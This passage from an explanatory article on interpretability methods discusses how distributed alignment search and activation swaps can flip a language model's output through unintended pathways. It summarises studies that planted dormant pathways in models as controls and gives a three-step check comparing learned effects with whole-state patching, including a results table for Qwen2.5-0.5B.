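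Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that the model normally relies on this direction should care which pathway changes the output, but one who only wants the model to write friendlier reviews may not. Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to DAS training that keeps the altered states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering the success rate. However, it reduces harmless and pernicious departures alike, so it does not show which kind an earlier result depended on.

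Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones does not show whether the output flipped for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some interventions activated them. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

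On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying successful swaps that depended on a hidden pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 where chance is 0.5. These swaps tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. One likely reason is that a swap never moves a state further than copying the whole source state would, so it can activate an unusual pathway without making the state look extreme.

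Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They limited each later MLP neuron to the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the effect remained. The test detected hidden pathways well, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

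DAS readily found the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the researchers trained DAS on models with pathways that the test could detect, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81–100% of its successful interventions. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range.

That low figure is compatible with the frequent excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in similar models. Liu and Chen's test monitors MLP neurons at the last word. If a swap makes the last word attend more to a negative verb, these neurons may behave as they do after any negative review. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task did depend on unusual neuron activity, but only when the researchers had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to contain the real signal.

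The problem gets worse as the method becomes more flexible. DAS is limited to straight directions, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers may use any non-linear function to translate between a model's states and the variables of a proposed algorithm. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, a sufficiently powerful function can match any algorithm to a network under certain assumptions.

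For sentiment, such a function could compute the reviewer's opinion from the individual words stored in the state, then change the state so that the model answers "great". The swap would succeed even if the model had never combined the words into an overall opinion. A linear probe direction is too simple to do this, which is a reason to prefer it, but DAS shows that a method restricted to one direction can still flip the output for the wrong reason.

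### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect together with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, with a confidence interval. Test the site both alone and together with one other position in the same layer, choose whichever gives the site the larger effect on the training pairs, and measure it on the test pairs.
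2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the swap with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five altered runs per test pair. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each effect given as a multiple of the total effect. All rows use the movie review except the one for "very", which uses the vaccination prompt.

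| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Share of DAS effect removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The verb at layer 10 appears more important than the adjective at layer 8 in the DAS column, but less important in the whole-state column. The last two rows show that an excess can have sources other than attention, so a swap that works with attention held fixed can still be misleading.

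A ratio below one does not confirm that the model uses the direction. In the three-number example, the illusory direction has an effect of 4 and the whole state has an effect of 6, a ratio of 0.67. In the network that copies its input, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state, a ratio of one. Both directions would pass because the check compares the sizes of effects, not their mechanisms.

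Conversely, a direction can still be useful when the ratio is above one. In the name task, the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), but Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence that later heads respond to it. The excess means only that the size of the effect overstates how much the model normally uses the direction.

A ratio near one also does not show that the direction carries sentiment, because whole-state patching copies every difference between two reviews, including length and genre. The check combines a site with at most one other position, so it can miss information that has an effect only when three or more positions change together.

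Telling a real sentiment direction from an illusory one with a similar effect requires some knowledge of the later layers. For GPT-2 small, a researcher could start with the circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced, remove the part of the probe direction that doesn't affect the circuit's attention heads, and repeat the swap. If the output still flipped, the flip would not depend on combining the removed part with a dormant one. The remaining part would also have to differ between ordinary positive and negative reviews, because swapping a value that is the same in both has no effect.
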